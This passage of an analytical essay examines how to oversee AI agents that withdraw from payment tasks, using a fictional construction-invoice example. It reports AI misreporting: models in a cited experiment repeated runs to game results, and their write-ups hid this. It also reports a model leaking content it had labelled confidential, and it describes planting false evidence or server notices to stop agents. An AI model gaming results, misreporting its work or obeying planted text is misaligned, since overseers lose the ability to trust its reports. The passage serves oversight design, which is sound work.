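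Something similar could happen to withdrawals. If a developer penalised agents for giving reasons that customers disliked, such as a suspicion about one of the customer's managers, the agents might learn to withdraw for the same reasons but write down blander ones. It would be safer to reward agents for withdrawing from the right tasks, without rewarding or penalising their written reasoning.

An agent's final account can also be less candid than its working notes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better training method. Both repeated nearly identical runs until random variation made their methods look better. In its transcript, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's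 left them out. Owen and Bye found that the write-ups, though not directly untrue, didn't disclose that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both.

Those agents had something to gain by looking successful, while an agent that withdraws may have less reason to embellish. Still, the experiment suggests that an overseer should compare the agent's stated reason with the transcript and tool log, at least for a sample of withdrawals. This comparison won't always reveal why the agent withdrew, because even a concern that an agent writes down may not determine what it does. Liu and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 reading out a label that marked a document as confidential and then producing the protected content anyway.

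A better check, which isn't possible with an auditor's resignation, is to change the alleged reason and see whether the agent still stops. Calder could do this with the Northgate invoice by running the agent 20 times on the original papers and 20 times on a copy with a different signature, in a test system that can't make payments. If the agent withdrew 18 times from the original and twice from the copy, the signature was probably the real reason. If it withdrew 18 times from the original and 17 times from the copy, something else was the real reason, perhaps the missing entry in the site diary or the supplier's name.

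### Planted evidence

An honest, careful agent can still stop a lawful payment if somebody gives it false evidence. A rival of Northgate might send Calder a forged complaint about undelivered scaffolding. Calder might also falsify evidence itself, because the agent's withdrawal could benefit it in a way that an auditor's resignation rarely benefits a client. If Calder was short of cash, a manager could put a doctored delivery note in the file, wait for the agent to withdraw, and let Northgate blame the software for the delay.

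Agents can be quite easy to stop. In Munirathinam's experiments, some Claude Code agents stopped because they trusted the server notice over their principal's claim that the owner had approved the work. This is sensible if the owner wrote the notice, but an intruder who could post text on the server could have exploited that trust.

More capable agents may be no harder to fool. The agents that did best on Liu and colleagues' flawed tasks noticed details such as the wrong year in the official register, so an attacker who could alter the register would stop exactly those agents.

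Suppose attackers plant convincing false evidence in 1,000 of the 999,000 lawful tasks, and the agent withdraws from 90% of these. Even with the low 0.05% rate of mistakes on the other lawful tasks, the agent would make 900 induced withdrawals, 900 justified ones and about 500 ordinary mistaken ones. The share of withdrawals that are justified would fall from 64% to 39%.

Auditors deal with this problem by getting evidence directly from third parties, as Deloitte did when it visited Longtop's banks. An agent could ask the haulier about the delivery. It should also record where each piece of evidence came from, so the controller can see whether the whole case depends on one email. Requiring two independent sources before every withdrawal would go too far, since a real fraud may leave only one trace.

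### Errors that every copy shares

If twenty audit firms separately resigned from twenty clients of the same bank, investors would have good reason to worry about the bank. Withdrawals by twenty copies of one model are much weaker evidence, because the copies can all make the same wrong inference. For example, Northgate might sign its delivery notes with software that inserts the same stored image each time, including a stray pen mark. Every copy of the agent that compared two such notes might suspect forgery, and hundreds of suppliers that use the software could lose payments in the same week.

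This limits what Calder can learn by asking a second session. If the two sessions' errors were fully independent, then at the rates in the first row of the table, both would withdraw from 810 unlawful tasks and about 100 lawful ones, so 89% of double withdrawals would be justified. If the second session repeated half of the first one's mistakes, the figure would be 14%, and if it repeated all of them, the second opinion would add no information.

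A model from another developer should help more, but it isn't fully independent either. *DeflectBench*, a 2026 benchmark, asked four models to write fallacious arguments. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 tended to refuse the same requests (their per-request refusal rates had a correlation of 0.68). No other pair exceeded 0.13, but the other two models almost never refused, so there was little to compare. The correlation also doesn't measure shared mistakes, because both models may be right to refuse the same request.

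Liu and colleagues' results are more direct evidence that models share errors, at least when they miss problems. In 16 of their 263 pairs, nearly all of the 17 models completed the sound task, but at most one properly held back from the flawed one. This would almost never happen if the models' errors were unrelated. If several agents have processed an invoice without objecting, Calder shouldn't count that as several independent assurances.

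### A reason to check

A withdrawal can be worth acting on even when it is probably mistaken. Suppose checking an invoice takes the controller 20 minutes and costs $20, and Calder loses the whole $18,400 if it pays a false one. Before the agent withdraws, the chance of a problem is 0.1% and the expected loss is $18.40, slightly less than the cost of a check. After it withdraws, even at the 1% rate of mistakes, the chance is about 8% and the expected loss is about $1,500, so a check is clearly worthwhile.

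The agent has also shown the controller where to look, and one phone call may settle the question. The withdrawal doesn't have to prove anything if somebody can quickly find better evidence.

This defence works for people who can check. Northgate's other customers can't inspect Calder's site diary, so if they heard about the withdrawal, they would have only the 8% to go on. They shouldn't stop dealing with Northgate for that reason alone.

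It also assumes that the controller has time to review every withdrawal. The 10,890 withdrawals in the first example would take 3,630 hours to review, about a year's work for two people. At the lower rate of mistakes, 1,400 withdrawals would take about 470 hours. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in eleven cases out of twelve may also start approving payments without reading the record. Calder could reasonably skip individual checks on invoices below about $240, where the expected loss is less than $20, and look for patterns across suppliers instead.

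*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this shortage of attention mathematically. Several agents each lack a piece of information and share access to one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. An agent can search the records, ask the person or work on other parts of its task. Delays, searches, interruptions and answers all carry a penalty, and the penalty for interrupting still applies if the agent later finds the answer and cancels its question.

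Each failed search makes another one less worthwhile. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the right delivery note is in Calder's files, and that a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 0.30 chance of success. Each failure makes it less likely that the note is there, so the chance falls to 0.21 for the second search, 0.14 for the third and 0.08 for the fourth. After two or three failures, the agent should probably ask.

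When the agent should ask also depends on the other agents. Wang and colleagues proved that no rule that considers each task separately is always best, because a question about a small invoice may delay the answer to a question about a large one. They tested a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases, its average loss was between 18% and 31% lower than under three standard rules for when to ask. An agent with other work to do can also gain by asking early, because the person may reply while it works. Calder's agent could query the Northgate invoice at once and pay the other suppliers while it waits.

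Wang and colleagues assume that successful searches and human answers are always correct. That is reasonable when a delivery note is missing, but not when forgery is suspected, because the note in the files may be false and the person who answers may have put it there. Calder can let its agents queue and cancel routine questions as the policy suggests, but a suspicion of fraud should stay open until the controller closes it herself.
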